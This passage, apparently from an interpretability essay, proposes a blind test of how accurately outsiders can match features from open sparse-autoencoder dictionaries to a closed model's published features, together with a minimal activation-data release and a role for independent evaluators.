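3. Prepare a release like Anthropic's for a few hundred hidden features, with labels, top excerpts, samples by activation level, a map of neighbours and a few steering results. Choose half the features at random and have someone pick the other half for being striking.
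4. Give the release and the searchable dictionary to matchers who can't see the hidden one. For each feature, they name a counterpart, a group of counterparts or "none", and state their confidence.
5. Reveal the correlations and score the answers.

The two main scores are:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{correct matches}}{\text{matches named}}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{correct matches}}{\text{hidden features with a counterpart}}$$

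Suppose the release covers 200 features, of which 60 have a counterpart. If the matchers propose 80 matches and 36 are correct, precision is 45% and recall is 60%. With only 80 matches, the precision estimate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so a useful test needs hundreds of features.

The scores depend on how a counterpart is defined. For the two embedding models, lowering the correlation threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 more than doubled the number of matching features. The test should therefore report results at several thresholds and count near misses separately. It should also include a steering or removal test, because two features can pass the correlation threshold and still have different effects.

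Repeating the test with different parts of the release, such as excerpts with and without labels, would show how much each kind of evidence adds. Comparing results for the random features with those for the striking ones would measure the effect of publication selection. A decoy dictionary from a randomised model would show how often matchers accept features that reflect only the text.

The test could be too easy in two ways. A language model used for matching may have seen the hidden features' labels on Neuronpedia, so the organisers should write new ones. The open models may also be more similar to each other than either is to Claude. Results from several pairs of models, including pairs whose models differ greatly in size, would give a better idea of how the error rate might change.

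### The smallest useful release

A company could make matching far more reliable without releasing its dictionary. The smallest useful release would be the activations of its published features on a fixed set of public text, including passages where they don't fire. Anyone could then run the same text through an open model and directly calculate correlations between the two models' features.

This would reveal much less than the model's full activations, which the shared-dictionary methods need. It would contain one number per feature at each position, but not the feature directions, the encoder weights or the number of dimensions. To avoid revealing the tokenizer, the company could report each feature's highest activation in each word instead of its activation on each token.

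The file for a release covering 1,000 features could fit in a few megabytes. In Anthropic's 34M dictionary, fewer than 300 of about 12 million working features are active on a typical token, so the average feature fires on at most about 1 token in 40,000, or 250 times in 10 million tokens. For 1,000 features, the file would need to list only about 250,000 activations. Some features fire much more rarely, so the collection should add passages about their concepts to a random sample of ordinary text. It should also mark the added passages so that users can correct for them.

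Such a release would provide texts on which the closed feature does not activate, which are missing today. Outsiders could also check whether the closed feature activates on an open feature's top examples, provided those texts were in the collection. The release would not show how features affect the model's answers. To measure that, the company could set each feature to zero on a fixed list of prompts and publish how much the answers change.

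Independent evaluators with inside access might be able to supply this information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays.

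Whether any of them could publish feature activations would depend on the scope of their access and what the companies treat as confidential. Goodfire would be well placed to try, since it has already trained and released dictionaries for Llama. Evaluators who couldn't publish the activations might still get permission to publish results. Inside the company, they could compare the closed features with an open dictionary and report only the correlations. They could also score outsiders' existing matches for Claude or GPT-4o, which would measure the error rate on the models that matter here.
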